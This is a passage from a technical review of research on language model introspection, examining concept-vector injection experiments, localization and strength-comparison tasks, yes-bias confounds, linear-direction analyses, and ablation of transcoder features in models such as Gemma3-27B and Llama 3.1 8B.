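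Researchers also disagree about whether detecting anomalies should count against introspection. Singh and colleagues require a second-order process, meaning a computation that takes a representation of another computation in the same system as its input. They point out that a model also reads its own hidden states when it judges the sentiment of a sentence, and nobody calls that introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more permissive. It argues that anomaly detection can be the first stage of an introspective report, and that Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation excludes only a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. This is a fair reading of the criterion, but a model that gives the same report for a strange instruction and for an altered residual stream is not reporting on its residual stream in particular.

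The comparison also depends on how well the two kinds of interference, prompts and injected vectors, match. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that researchers match random vectors to concept vectors by length, which equalizes the size of the disturbance but not the damage it does. Singh and colleagues match the instruction and the vector by concept, but one may still disrupt the model's processing far more than the other. If a model reports only severe disruption, this difference in severity could make it seem to distinguish the two kinds, or fail to. A fairer test would first measure how much each manipulation harms the model's performance on an unrelated task, then ask the model to tell apart a prompt and an injection that do equal harm.

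## Tasks in which saying yes does not help

A researcher can also get around the bias by asking questions that can't be answered with "Yes". If the model must say where an injection is, or which of two injections is stronger, a push toward "Yes" only raises the score of a word that isn't among the possible answers.

Godet, who had earlier attributed the yes answers of small models to noise, proposed a task in which saying yes does not help in *Introspection via localization* (2025). The model reads the usual story about an experimenter and then five numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." Godet adds a concept vector to the tokens of one sentence and writes the start of the reply: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The next token is the model's answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Models began to do better than chance at about a billion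 parameters, and accuracy rose with size. Gemma3-27B got 49 of 50 predictions right (98%) with injection at layer 18 of 62. Godet wrote that he had been sceptical about introspection in language models and hadn't expected the task to work in such small models.

### Which of ten sentences?

Hahami and colleagues used the same prompt with ten sentences on Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose yes/no answers they had traced to a general push toward yes. For each trial, they drew ten sentences from a list of 100 and ran the model ten times on the same text, applying the vector to a different sentence each time, from first to last. They took the number from 1 to 10 with the highest logit as the model's answer.

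This rotation removes any advantage from a favourite number. Suppose the model's answers do not depend on where the injection is, and let *q*₁ to *q*₁₀ be the shares of its answers that name each sentence. Its accuracy over the ten runs is then

(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₁₀) / 10 = 1/10

whatever the individual shares are. A model that always answers "3" scores 10%, and so does one that picks the sentence with the most striking text, or one in which the bread vector happens to favour the number 7. Apart from sampling error, a higher score requires information about the location of the injection to reach the answer.

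Accuracy was 88% with injection at layer 2 and strength 5, 76% at layer 3 and strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. From layer 11 onward, it was at or below chance (10%). The 88% is the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each combination covers thousands of predictions, so luck cannot explain a result so far above chance.

### Which of two injections is stronger?

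In the second task, Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, for example 7 and 3, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. A model that answers "1" regardless of the strengths gets one of the two questions right, for a score of 50%.

The best result was 83%, for strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3. Strengths 2 and 6 gave 73% at the same layer. The average for layers 15 to 30 was 47%, about chance.

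Hahami and colleagues calculated these percentages from logits, not from the model's answers. They took the difference between the logits for "1" and "2" with injection, subtracted the same difference without injection, and counted a result as correct if the remainder had the right sign. Suppose the difference is +3 without injection, +3.4 when the first sentence has the stronger injection and +2.6 when the second has. The model would answer "1" both times, but the score would be 100%. The 83% therefore measures how often relative strength moves the logits in the right direction, which is not the same as how often the model would name the right sentence. The localization score was calculated without this subtraction.

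### Attention and the fading of the injection

The model answers at a later token than the injected ones, so attention in the layers after the injection must carry the signal to that token. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) checked this in OLMo 3, an open model, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. When they blocked attention to the injected tokens in those layers, the activations at later tokens were exactly the same as without the injection.

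To follow the signal in Llama, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and recorded how attention from the final token changed. For each attention head, they checked whether attention increased most toward the injected sentence. In layer 3, this was true of all 32 heads on every trial. On average, it was true of 67% to 97% of heads in layers 4 to 8 and 37% in layers 20 to 31, compared with their chance level of 20%.

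That chance level is too low for layer 3. The injection has changed only the injected sentence's tokens by then, so a head can give them either more attention or less. If it gives them more, every other sentence gets slightly less, and the head counts as correct. A head would therefore be correct about half the time by chance. Even so, all 32 heads gave the injected sentence more attention. Heads in one layer normally do different jobs, so this looks more like a conspicuous sentence drawing attention than a mechanism for monitoring internal states. Hahami and colleagues also conclude that the model uses general-purpose attention rather than a specialized circuit.

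The answer forms more slowly. The logit lens gave the correct sentence number 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 would leave few layers in which to form the answer, which plausibly explains why late injections fail.

Hahami and colleagues give a second reason, which is that the network gradually erases the injection. After an early injection, the residual stream returned toward its normal direction, and its component along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially. This fading may explain why weak injections are hard to locate. It doesn't explain why late injections are hard to locate, because fading should hurt early injections most, since they pass through more layers before the output.

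Accuracy may also fall with depth because the residual stream usually grows, so a vector of fixed length disturbs later layers relatively less. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Rubin and colleagues scaled their vectors to the typical activation at each layer and still found a steep decline. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy fell from 89.6% with injection at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6. Success at early layers is also weak evidence about Claude's yes answers, which Lindsey obtained with much later injections.

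### Training a model to find the injection

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* applies both tasks to three Llama and three Gemma models. With five sentences, the best localization accuracy was about 65% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 88% for the 8-billion-parameter one, while the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

The researchers then trained the Llama models on localization. Each example had ten sentences and one injection, and the training increased the probability of the right number. The best version used concept vectors and a randomly chosen layer. These are averages over many layers and strengths, with injections of concepts that the training had not used:

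| Model | Localization, before → after (chance 10%) | Strength comparison, before → after (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

Localization improves greatly in the smallest model but less in larger ones, perhaps because training used injections only at layers 0 to 15. Those are all the layers of the 1B model but only half the layers of the 8B model.

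The paper also claims that the ability carries over to strength comparison, which was not part of the training. Its main evidence is that the 1B model's score rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in a version that also learned to name the concept. The final score is close to chance, since a model that ignored the strengths but always answered "1" or "2" would score 50%. To score only 30% before training, the model must have either favoured the weaker injection or often produced some other token. The best single setting provides better evidence, with the 1B model rising from 49.9% to 100%. But if the average stayed near 50%, the trained model must have done much worse than chance in other settings. It may have learned to detect disturbances of the size it saw in training, which went up to strength 10, whereas one of the test pairs was 10 and 50.

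The training results show that a small model can learn to use the trace of an injection, but they are weaker evidence about what the model could do before training. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their study because training may add a task-specific mechanism. Every training example also contained an injection, so the models learned to locate an injection but not to detect whether one was present.

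### A sentence that stands out

Godet argued that only introspection could produce high accuracy on his task. The rotation rules out a preference for certain numbers, but the model might pick the injected sentence just because it seems odd.

When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" under the same injection, accuracy fell to chance, which is evidence that injection does not draw the model to the injected sentence whatever the question is. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly on eight models in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed one of two sentences, by setting random activations to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise, and asked which sentence was perturbed. All the models reached about 80% accuracy or more at sufficient strength, and most reached 100%. When asked instead which sentence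 was about a topic such as animals, the models still answered correctly at moderate strengths, so the disturbance affected the answer only when it was relevant to the question.

An injection can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with introspection. A reader of Godet's post asked Qwen2.5-14B several questions under the same injections. The model chose the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when asked about an injected thought, 90.0% when asked which sentence was most abstract, and 80.4% when asked which stood out. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. Godet took the result as confirmation that the model perceives the injection. The same result would also be expected if the vector changed the sentence's apparent meaning and the model chose the one that no longer fitted with the others.

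Another reader left the activations alone and changed the text of one sentence. Qwen2.5-14B named a sentence with typing errors as the location of the injected thought 100% of the time, and one translated into French 87.2% of the time. This is not very damaging by itself, because the model had been told that there was an injection and the altered sentence was the most sensible guess. It is worse that when one sentence had a real injection and another had typing errors, the model chose the errors 93.8% of the time and the injection 6.1%. Warning it about a decoy hardly helped. French was less distracting, and the model chose the injected sentence 60.1% of the time and the French one 36.6%. These are informal results from one forum discussion, but they agree with Singh and colleagues' finding that models confuse strange instructions with injections.

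The trace that a model needs for the task is also easy to read. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to find the injected sentence from the residual stream at the last token. They used vectors four times as long as a typical activation, injected at layer 0:

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
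| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1% because there were nine sentences. Even a model with random weights carries some information about the location to the end of the prompt, so the presence of that information cannot depend on a learned ability to monitor internal states. The model later learns to turn the information into an answer. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the probe does not show that the model uses the same features, but the probe's result makes success at localization less impressive than it first appears.

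### From where to whether

Localization only requires the model to compare sentences and choose the most disturbed one. The model doesn't have to decide whether any sentence is disturbed enough to count as injected, as it would to answer yes or no.

Suppose the model computes a disturbance score for each sentence. The scores average 0 for normal sentences and 2 for injected ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Given one sentence of each kind, choosing the higher score finds the injection 92% of the time. If the model instead judges each sentence alone and says yes only when the score is above 3.1, it falsely flags about one normal sentence in 1,000 but detects only 14% of injections. The same signal can therefore produce accurate localization even when the model rarely reports an injection.

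Godet suggested that the bottleneck may be the model's willingness to report an injection. Fornasiere and colleagues' results for Olmo3.1-32B fit this suggestion. The model located disturbances with over 95% accuracy but rarely answered yes when asked whether there was one. They traced this to a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, which made the model less likely to say yes when uncertain but no less sensitive to disturbances.

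Llama 3.1 8B is different because its logits shifted equally on the introspection question and the controls. A strict threshold would hide a signal from the model's answers but not from its logits, so it does not explain this result. The model's localization shows that it has information about the injection, but that information evidently contributes almost nothing to its yes answers. A model can therefore pass the localization task even when its yes answers are pure bias, so success on one task does not establish success on the other.

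A better test of both abilities would let the model answer that nothing happened. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* adds a vector to one of ten labelled tokens or to none, and lets the model answer with one of the labels or "none". Gemma-3-12B named the right token on 66.0% of trials with an injection and answered "none" on 87.8% of trials without one, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general.

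Models reported an injection no more often with random vectors of the same size than with no vector. The researchers take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector, but they had chosen the layer and strength to suit concept vectors. Fornasiere and colleagues' models easily located random noise, although that noise affected every layer and a whole sentence, and the models had to choose between two sentences. The random-vector study also had a control that replaced one token with a different word and injected nothing, and the models seldom picked the replacement. This is weak evidence about whether models notice odd text, because a different word is hardly odd in a list of mostly unrelated words.

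The "none" option partly brings back the original problem, since an injection could lower the score of "none" just as it raises the score of "Yes". The model would then claim an injection more often without locating it correctly more often. Some models tend to claim an injection even when there isn't one. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" on only 4 of 30 trials without an injection, yet it named the right token on 35.7% of trials with one. Its answers therefore gave information about where an injection was, but very little about whether there had been one.

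## Whether one direction separates detected from undetected concepts

Tasks without a yes/no answer avoid the bias, but they don't explain why a model says yes to some injected concepts and no to others. The linear confound explains this by assuming that injecting a concept vector *v* at strength *α* adds *α* (*w* · *v*) to the Yes–No logit difference, where *w* is one fixed direction. The model should then report the concepts whose vectors have a large component along *w*, regardless of the vectors' other properties. Researchers can check this prediction against the vectors themselves.

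Macar and colleagues tested whether one direction separates detected from undetected concepts in Gemma3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They made vectors for 500 concepts, Lindsey's 50 and 450 others. They injected each vector at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4, the setting with the highest introspection rate. They ran 100 trials per concept, so the standard error of each detection rate is at most five percentage points.

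Detection rates for individual concepts range from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 38.2%. The model never reported 63 of the concepts and reported 55 of them on at least 90% of trials. Garlic reached 100% and trees 97%, while irony, karma, silk and mirrors were at zero. Concrete, distinctive things tend to have high rates, though pillows are concrete and were also at zero. An injection can affect the reply even when the model fails to detect it. Under the "irony" vector, the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke.

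### Dividing the concepts and the vectors

Macar and colleagues split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 detected and 258 undetected concepts. They chose the threshold at which linear discriminant analysis, a method that classifies items by their position along a single direction, best predicted a concept's group. The method achieved 75.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If anything, this choice favors the linear confound, because it makes the groups as easy as possible to separate with one direction. The labels are crude, though, since the model may miss a "detected" concept on two trials out of three.

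The mean-difference direction is the average vector of the detected concepts minus the average vector of the undetected ones:

*d* = mean of *v* (detected) − mean of *v* (undetected)

Let *d̂* be the same direction rescaled to length one. Every concept vector is then the sum of two parts:

*v* = (*v* · *d̂*) *d̂* + *r*

The projection *v* · *d̂* is a single number that measures how far the vector *v* extends along *d*. The residual *r* is the part of *v* at right angles to *d*. Since the vectors have 5,376 coordinates, the residual contains nearly all the detail about a concept.

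### Swapping the parts

If detection depends only on the projection, a detected concept that receives the projection of an undetected one should become undetected, and a new residual should make no difference. Macar and colleagues tried both swaps, each time taking the new part from a random concept in the other group:

| Concepts | Original vectors | Projection swapped | Residual swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
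| Detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Undetected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap moves the detection rate roughly halfway toward the other group's. Macar and colleagues conclude that both parts carry information relevant to detection, so *d* alone does not determine which concepts the model reports.

The four altered rates come from only two kinds of hybrid. Swapping the residual of a detected concept combines a detected projection with an undetected residual, and so does swapping the projection of an undetected concept. If the donors are random, these two swaps should give the same rate apart from sampling error, but the rates are 44.4% and 34.2%. The rates for the opposite combination, an undetected projection with a detected residual, are 39.0% and 32.8%. In both cases the rate is higher when the original vector belonged to a detected concept, so some other property of that vector,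 such as its length, may have survived the swap. The paper treats the residual as the weaker influence on detected concepts because 44.4% is higher than 39.0%, but that difference is too small to interpret when rates for the same combination differ by more.

Averaging each pair gives 39.3% for hybrids with a detected projection and 35.9% for hybrids with a detected residual. A detected projection adds about 30 points with either residual, and a detected residual adds about 27 points with either projection. The two effects add up, as they might if both parts contributed to one weighted sum.

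### How one direction can leave a signal in the residual

The swap test would rule out all single directions only if *d* were the best candidate for *w*. It may not be, because a difference between group means tends to point toward the directions in which the vectors vary most.

Suppose vectors have two independent coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the model outputs "yes" whenever their sum is positive. The true direction is then *w* = (1, 1), because both coordinates count equally. Among vectors with a positive sum, the average of each coordinate rises in proportion to its covariance with the sum, which is 9 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. The mean-difference direction is therefore (9, 1), which is much closer to the first axis than *w* is.

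Subtracting a vector's component along (9, 1) leaves a residual that points along (−1, 9) or in the opposite direction. Moving one unit along (−1, 9) changes the sum of the coordinates by 8/√82, or about 0.88, so the residual still affects the answer even though the model uses only one direction. If the coordinates follow normal distributions, replacing the detected vectors' residuals with residuals from the undetected group changes 12.5% of their answers to no.

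The effect can be much larger. With the same variances but a true direction of (1, 9), the mean difference points along (1, 1). The model outputs yes for only 66% of the detected vectors after a residual swap and 34% after a projection swap. More uneven variances can bring these two figures closer together.

Gemma's concept vectors vary very unevenly across directions. Macar and colleagues rescaled the 500 vectors to length one and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The first component accounts for 18.4% of the variance, more than a hundred times the average of about 0.16% for the others, of which there are at most 498. The mean-difference direction nearly coincides with this first component, with a cosine of 0.97. It may point there because that direction matters most for detection, or because the vectors vary so much along it, even if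 *w* lies mostly elsewhere. The swap rates alone don't show which is true.

### A sharper prediction for the same swap

The linear confound predicts the swap's effect on the average logit difference more exactly than its effect on the detection rate. Removing the projection onto *d* removes the whole difference between the group means, so the residuals of detected and undetected concepts have the same average. Under a linear rule, swapping residuals between the groups therefore leaves each group's average Yes–No logit difference unchanged, as long as every donor is equally likely. The swap only spreads the logit differences of individual concepts further above and below that average.

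The published rates fit the linear confound poorly. The detected concepts had an average detection rate of 66.1%, with few if any below a third, which implies average log-odds of at least about +0.67 in favor of detection. If swapping residuals spreads the concepts symmetrically around a positive average, the model should still claim detection on more than half of the trials. It claimed detection on 44.4%, or 34.2% by the other estimate.

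The argument isn't conclusive. The spread could be lopsided, and some hybrids may have produced garbled replies, which the grader counted as failures to detect. Measuring the logit difference before and after the swap would avoid both problems. Another useful control would be to swap residuals among the detected concepts. Under a linear rule with normally distributed vectors, the residuals of detected and undetected concepts would have the same distribution, so this swap should lower detection as much as taking residuals from undetected concepts does. If detection stays high after this swap, the residuals of detected concepts share something that a single direction does not capture. Macar and colleagues report only swaps between the groups.

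### The same test with a fitted direction

Macar and colleagues repeated the swaps with a direction from ridge regression. This method fits a weight for each of the 5,376 coordinates so that the weighted sum predicts the detection rate, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The weighted sum is a dot product with the vector of weights, so that vector is another estimate of a single *w*. This estimate accounts for the uneven variances. In the two-coordinate example, regression with enough data would find (1, 1), whereas the mean difference gives (9, 1).

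| Concepts | Original vectors | Ridge projection swapped | Residual swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 65.3% | 49.6% | 31.6% |
| Undetected | 9.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |

Here the residual matters more than the projection. If the linear confound explanation were correct and regression had found *w* exactly, the residual would have no effect.

But the regression estimated 5,376 weights from only 500 concepts, so it can't have located *w* precisely. The penalty also biases the estimate toward directions of high variance, though less than the mean difference is biased toward them. By a rough calculation from the published vector lengths, the chosen penalty shrinks the weight on the first principal component by less than 1%, but the weight on a component of average variance by more than 40%.

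The ridge direction and *d* have a cosine of 0.39, an angle of about 67 degrees. Macar and colleagues infer that the two directions capture complementary structure, but both could be imperfect estimates of the same *w* that differ because the methods treat variance differently. The low cosine also helps explain the second set of swaps. The component of *d* perpendicular to the ridge direction has about 92% of *d*'s length, so swapping the ridge residual exchanges most of the average difference between the groups. A large effect from that swap is therefore unsurprising, whether or not the model follows a linear rule.

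### Injecting a difference and its reverse

Another test doesn't require estimating *w*. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. Under the linear confound, at most one of these injections can make the model claim detection more often than it does without injection.

The researchers tested 1,000 random pairs of detected concepts and 1,000 of undetected concepts. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the detected pairs and 3.2% of the undetected pairs. Since the model made no false claims in the control trials, even 3.2% is hard to reconcile with a linear rule, and 23.3% is far too high for one. This doesn't depend on whether *d* or the ridge direction is a good estimate, because the linear rule's prediction holds for every possible *w*.

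In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues removed the component along *d* from the detected vectors and found the three directions along which the remainders varied most. One separates casual from formal topics, another concrete from abstract ones, and the third emotions from careers. Each direction triggered detection by itself when injected strongly enough, and so did its reverse. The model can claim detection whether an injection moves its activations toward formality or toward casualness, which no linear rule allows.

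A bias that depends on the size of the injection could still make the model answer yes in both directions. The average cosine between concept vectors is close to zero, so the difference between two of them is typically about 1.4 times as long as either. Unless the researchers rescaled it, A − B disturbs the model more than a single concept does at the same strength. But if size alone caused the yes answers, detected and undetected pairs should produce them at about the same rate, provided their differences have similar lengths, and the two rates differ by a factor of seven. Random vectors also did not raise reports of injection in the ten-token localization task, which is further evidence against an effect of size alone.

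The test with reversed vectors can still miss a bias that responds to some directions more than others but ignores the sign. For example, an injection might favor "Yes" on every question in proportion to the square of its component along the axis from casual to formal. Ruling this out requires unrelated questions. If A − B and B − A both produce a yes to the introspection question, researchers should also ask the model, under the same two injections, whether the Earth is flat and compare the logit shifts.

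A shift toward uncertainty alone can't explain pairs in which both rates exceed one half. It could contribute to pairs with lower rates, and could affect detected pairs more often if their vectors disrupt the model more.

The result also counts against the idea that Gemma is a general detector of foreign activity. Such a detector should usually detect an injection in either direction, but more than three quarters of the detected pairs were detected in only one. The model evidently responds to particular kinds of disturbance, and for many of them detection depends on the direction.

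### Predicting the detection rate

Macar and colleagues also asked how well different measurements predict the detection rates of the 500 concepts. They report *R*², the share of the variation in detection rates that a prediction accounts for, on concepts that they left out when fitting it:

| Information used | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean-difference direction | 0.309 |
| Whole concept vector, by ridge regression | 0.444 |
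| 4,500 transcoder features from layers 38 to 61 | 0.624 |

A transcoder is a trained replacement for part of a layer, built so that its individual units, called features, are easier to interpret. These features predict detection better than either prediction from the vectors, so Macar and colleagues conclude that detection involves a higher-dimensional, nonlinear computation on top of the injected vectors.

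The improvement from 0.309 to 0.444 is not evidence that a single direction is not enough, because the regression takes in the whole vector but still reduces it to its component along one direction. The improvement shows that the ridge direction predicts detection better than *d* does, as one would expect if *d* is a distorted estimate of *w*. Only the comparison between 0.444 and 0.624 could provide evidence that more than one direction is needed.

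Noise in the rates cannot explain why the best single direction reaches only 0.444, because with 100 trials per concept, random error should make up no more than about 3% of the variance. But a linear fit to the rates would be imperfect even if the linear confound were exactly true, since the confound is linear in logits. Concepts with logit differences of −5 and −10 have nearly the same yes rates, 0.7% and 0.005%, but a linear fit would have to predict quite different rates for them. This problem is worst near 0% and 100%, where many concepts lie.

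An appendix reports the AUC, which largely avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random detected concept above a random undetected one. It is 0.822 for the projection onto *d*, 0.857 for the whole vectors and 0.898 for the features. Between the whole vectors and the features, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 14.3% to 10.2%, a reduction of nearly 30%. The unexplained variance falls by about a third, as the explained variance rises from 0.444 to 0.624. The features' advantage is therefore probably not just an effect of predicting rates with a straight line.

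The higher score may instead come from where the researchers measured the features. Layers 38 to 61 include the model's last layers, and the measurement is at the last token before the reply, when the model has already computed most of its answer. If the linear confound were real, a few late features could reflect the final balance between "Yes" and "No" and predict detection almost perfectly. A regression on the original vectors would do much worse simply because it has to learn thousands of weights from 500 examples. So the higher score does not show that the computation behind the answer is nonlinear or uses many directions.

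A fairer comparison would keep the input the same and change only the kind of rule. For instance, researchers could predict the logit difference from the concept vectors with a linear model, then add the squares of the components along the leading directions. The results with reversed vectors suggest the squares should help. Repeating the regression with several thousand concepts would also be useful. If *R*² kept rising with the number of concepts, 0.444 would reflect a shortage of data more than a limit of linear rules.

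Researchers can calculate a version of *w* without detection rates. The gradient of the Yes–No logit difference with respect to the residual stream at layer 37 gives the direction in which a small injection raises that difference fastest. If the linear confound held at injection strengths up to 4, a vector's component along this gradient would predict its full effect on the difference.

### What the mean-difference direction represents

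Whatever its relation to *w*, the mean-difference direction does affect detection. Macar and colleagues injected vectors on the line from the average undetected vector to the average detected one, and beyond:

*v* = mean (undetected) + *t* × *d*

This is the undetected average at *t* = 0 and the detected average at *t* = 1. The detection rate rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at about *t* = 1.15. The linear confound predicts this shape, because the logit difference would rise linearly with *t* and the softmax would turn that line into an S-shaped curve, but a detector with a threshold would produce much the same shape.

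To find out what *d* represents, the researchers applied the logit lens and found that it promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". They also measured activations along *d* for various prompts. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects had high values, while self-corrections, abstract concepts and questions about a language model's identity had low ones. In a sample of ordinary text, scientific abstracts and legal documents scored high, and opinion pieces, marketing copy and hedged statements scored low. The axis seems to run from factual, confident content to uncertain content.

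The vectors that Gemma detects at the highest rates point away from confusion on average. One would expect them to point toward it if injections produced a yes by confusing the model. This argues against the idea that a shift toward uncertainty explains why Gemma reports some concepts and not others. The evidence is indirect, because a vector that represents factual content may still weaken the model's answer to an unrelated question.

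Macar and colleagues suggest that the direction classifies factual content, and that the model reuses this classifier when asked about injected thoughts. Concepts with a large component along the direction would then be more anomalous out of context. This is plausible, since questions about the model's identity lie at the low end of the direction. The introspection question probably lies there too, so a strongly factual injection would contrast with the surrounding text.

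Their steering experiment suggests a less favorable explanation. When they added *d* to the model's activations on a range of ordinary prompts, its replies became more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious, but not more surprised, according to a language model that graded them. A model in that state might be more likely to claim something exciting about itself, and Gemma's successful replies often have that tone. Under the "chocolate" vector, for example, the reply began "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." But an assertive model could also firmly deny an injection, and the style scores do not show whether *d* makes the model say yes more often.

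The researchers found a different pattern when they computed the mean difference at layer 45, after the model had processed the injection for several layers. Steering along that direction also increased assertiveness, but it made the replies sound much more surprised too. Macar and colleagues infer that the later activations contain a signal of anomaly or novelty that the original vectors lack. That fits with detection, but the later direction comes from trials in which the model was more often about to report an injected thought, so it may partly represent the surprised tone of such a report.

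Length is one of two simpler properties of the vectors that do not explain the detection rates. Macar and colleagues examined it and ruled it out. The lengths have a standard deviation of about a fifth of their mean, so this check shows only that modest differences in length do not determine which concepts the model reports. All the injections may still be large enough to affect its answers in some common way.

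Macar and colleagues also measured how easily the concept's name can be read from the vector, using the highest score that the output matrix gives to the name when applied to the vector. This score had a rank correlation of 0.367 with detection, compared with 0.607 for the projection onto *d*. The highest score for any word in the vocabulary had almost no correlation with detection (0.087). When they rotated undetected vectors toward the nearest word in the output matrix, detection did not increase. A concept is therefore not detected merely because its vector points toward some word.

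These checks cover names and words in general, but don't test specifically for a bias toward "Yes" over "No". One way to do so would be to subtract the output matrix's row for "No" from its row for "Yes", then measure whether concepts with a larger component along this difference have higher detection rates. A weak correlation would rule out only the most direct form of the bias, because the 24 layers after the injection can use other components to make "Yes" more likely.

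### A direction built from other questions

The linear confound concerns a direction that promotes affirmative answers in general, but Macar and colleagues did not derive any of their directions from such answers. They derived both *d* and the ridge direction from detection rates on the introspection question. Even if one of these directions had fully explained which concepts the model detected, that would not have shown a bias, because a model could also represent "something foreign is present" along a single direction and report it accurately.

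The hypothesis calls for a direction from unrelated questions. Researchers could record the residual stream at layer 37 on the last token of several hundred such questions, and subtract the average for those that the model answers no from the average for those that it answers yes:

*y* = mean of *h* (answer yes) − mean of *h* (answer no)

The questions should come in pairs such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Is the Earth flat?", so that differences in topic cancel out. Some pairs should make No the correct answer for the true claim, for example by asking whether the claim is false. Otherwise *y* might represent truth instead of agreement. A mean difference also leans toward high-variance directions here, so comparing *y* with the average gradient of the Yes–No logit difference on the same questions would be sensible. Before using either direction, researchers should check that injecting it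 makes Yes more likely on held-out questions.

Researchers could then test whether a concept vector's component along *y*, the general yes direction, predicts how often the concept is detected. They could also remove that component from every vector before injecting it. If detection hardly changed, alignment with *y* would explain little. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because removing a component also makes the vector smaller. Researchers would need to compare the drop with the effect of removing an equally large component along a random direction.

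The abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes detection as "not reducible to a single linear confound". In the body, Macar and colleagues say that alignment with one direction that favors yes may contribute to detection but cannot fully explain it. The reversed vectors support this well for Gemma3-27B at the tested settings. In their discussion, they also say the results are hard to reconcile with a general bias toward affirmative answers. The geometry of the vectors cannot establish this stronger claim, because such a bias need not be linear.

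The narrower claim, that a single direction contributes to detection but cannot fully explain it, is also consistent with either a small or a large contribution. If removing *y* lowered the average rate for detected concepts from 66% to 60%, the linear bias would have only a minor effect. If the rate instead fell to 15%, and an equally large change along a random direction had no such effect, most of the yes answers would depend on the bias.

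## Which internal components carry the detection signal

In Gemma3-27B, the 24 layers after the usual injection layer process the concept vector before the model answers yes or no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports experiments that interfere with those layers directly, and traces much of the effect to features that normally promote "No" and that injection suppresses. The experiments don't establish that injection suppresses these features only when the question is about injected thoughts.

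### Ablating and patching whole layers

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. To test whether either part matters for detection, researchers can ablate it, which here means replacing its output during injection with its average output without injection. If detection falls, it depended on that part's response to the injection. Researchers can also patch the part by copying its output from a run with injection into a run without injection. If the model then claims to detect a thought, that output is enough to cause the claim.

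Macar and colleagues used both ablation and patching to test every layer after the injection, with 500 concepts. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. Ablating it cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, and it was the only component that clearly raised detection when its output was patched into runs without injection. Ablating it also caused the largest drop when they injected at layer 29 instead of layer 37. Ablating any one attention layer had little effect.

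The paper describes the MLPs at about this depth as necessary and sufficient for detection. "Necessary" is too strong for layer 45, because about 62% of the detections remain without it. Attention as a whole could still be important even though removing a single attention layer has a weak effect, since other layers may compensate for the missing one.

### Features that promote "No"

To look inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream, produces a number called its activation, and adds a fixed direction *u* to the MLP's output in proportion to that number. To change one feature without disturbing the others, the researchers added

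(*T* − *F*) × *u*

to the output, where *F* is the feature's current activation and *T* is the activation they wanted. In runs with injection, they ablated a feature by setting *T* to its value without injection. In runs without injection, they patched it by setting *T* to its value with injection. They made these changes at the last token of the prompt.

They ranked the features by how strongly each one directly favours "Yes" over "No":

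score = activation × *u* · (output row for "Yes" − output row for "No")

The 200 features with the most negative scores are the candidate gate features. They lie mostly in layers 45 to 61. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is active around emphatic refusals and denials, such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO". Another is active just before "no" in phrases such as "to no avail".

| Features | Ablated in runs with injection | Patched into runs without injection |
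|---|---|---|
| 200 that most promote "No" (gates) | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Detection rises to 25.1% at most |
| 200 that most promote "Yes" | Almost no change | Detection stays near zero |

Injection suppresses the gates, so ablating them in this sense turns them back on. The researchers selected these features for promoting "No", so restoring them pushes the answer toward "No" whether the original "Yes" came from detection or from bias. This makes the drop to 10.1% less surprising. The drop still shows that injection weakens the gates a great deal, since restoring them removes three quarters of the detections.

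The patching result is more informative. With no vector injected, patching in the gates' lowered activations was enough to make the model falsely claim to detect an injected thought on up to a quarter of trials. The model's answer evidently depends on the state of these features, so anything else that lowered their activations as much would probably have the same effect.

The gates affect whether the model claims to detect a concept more than whether it names the concept correctly. When the researchers wrote the claim into the reply, restoring the gates only reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore use partly separate routes, which is consistent with both the introspective account and the bias account.

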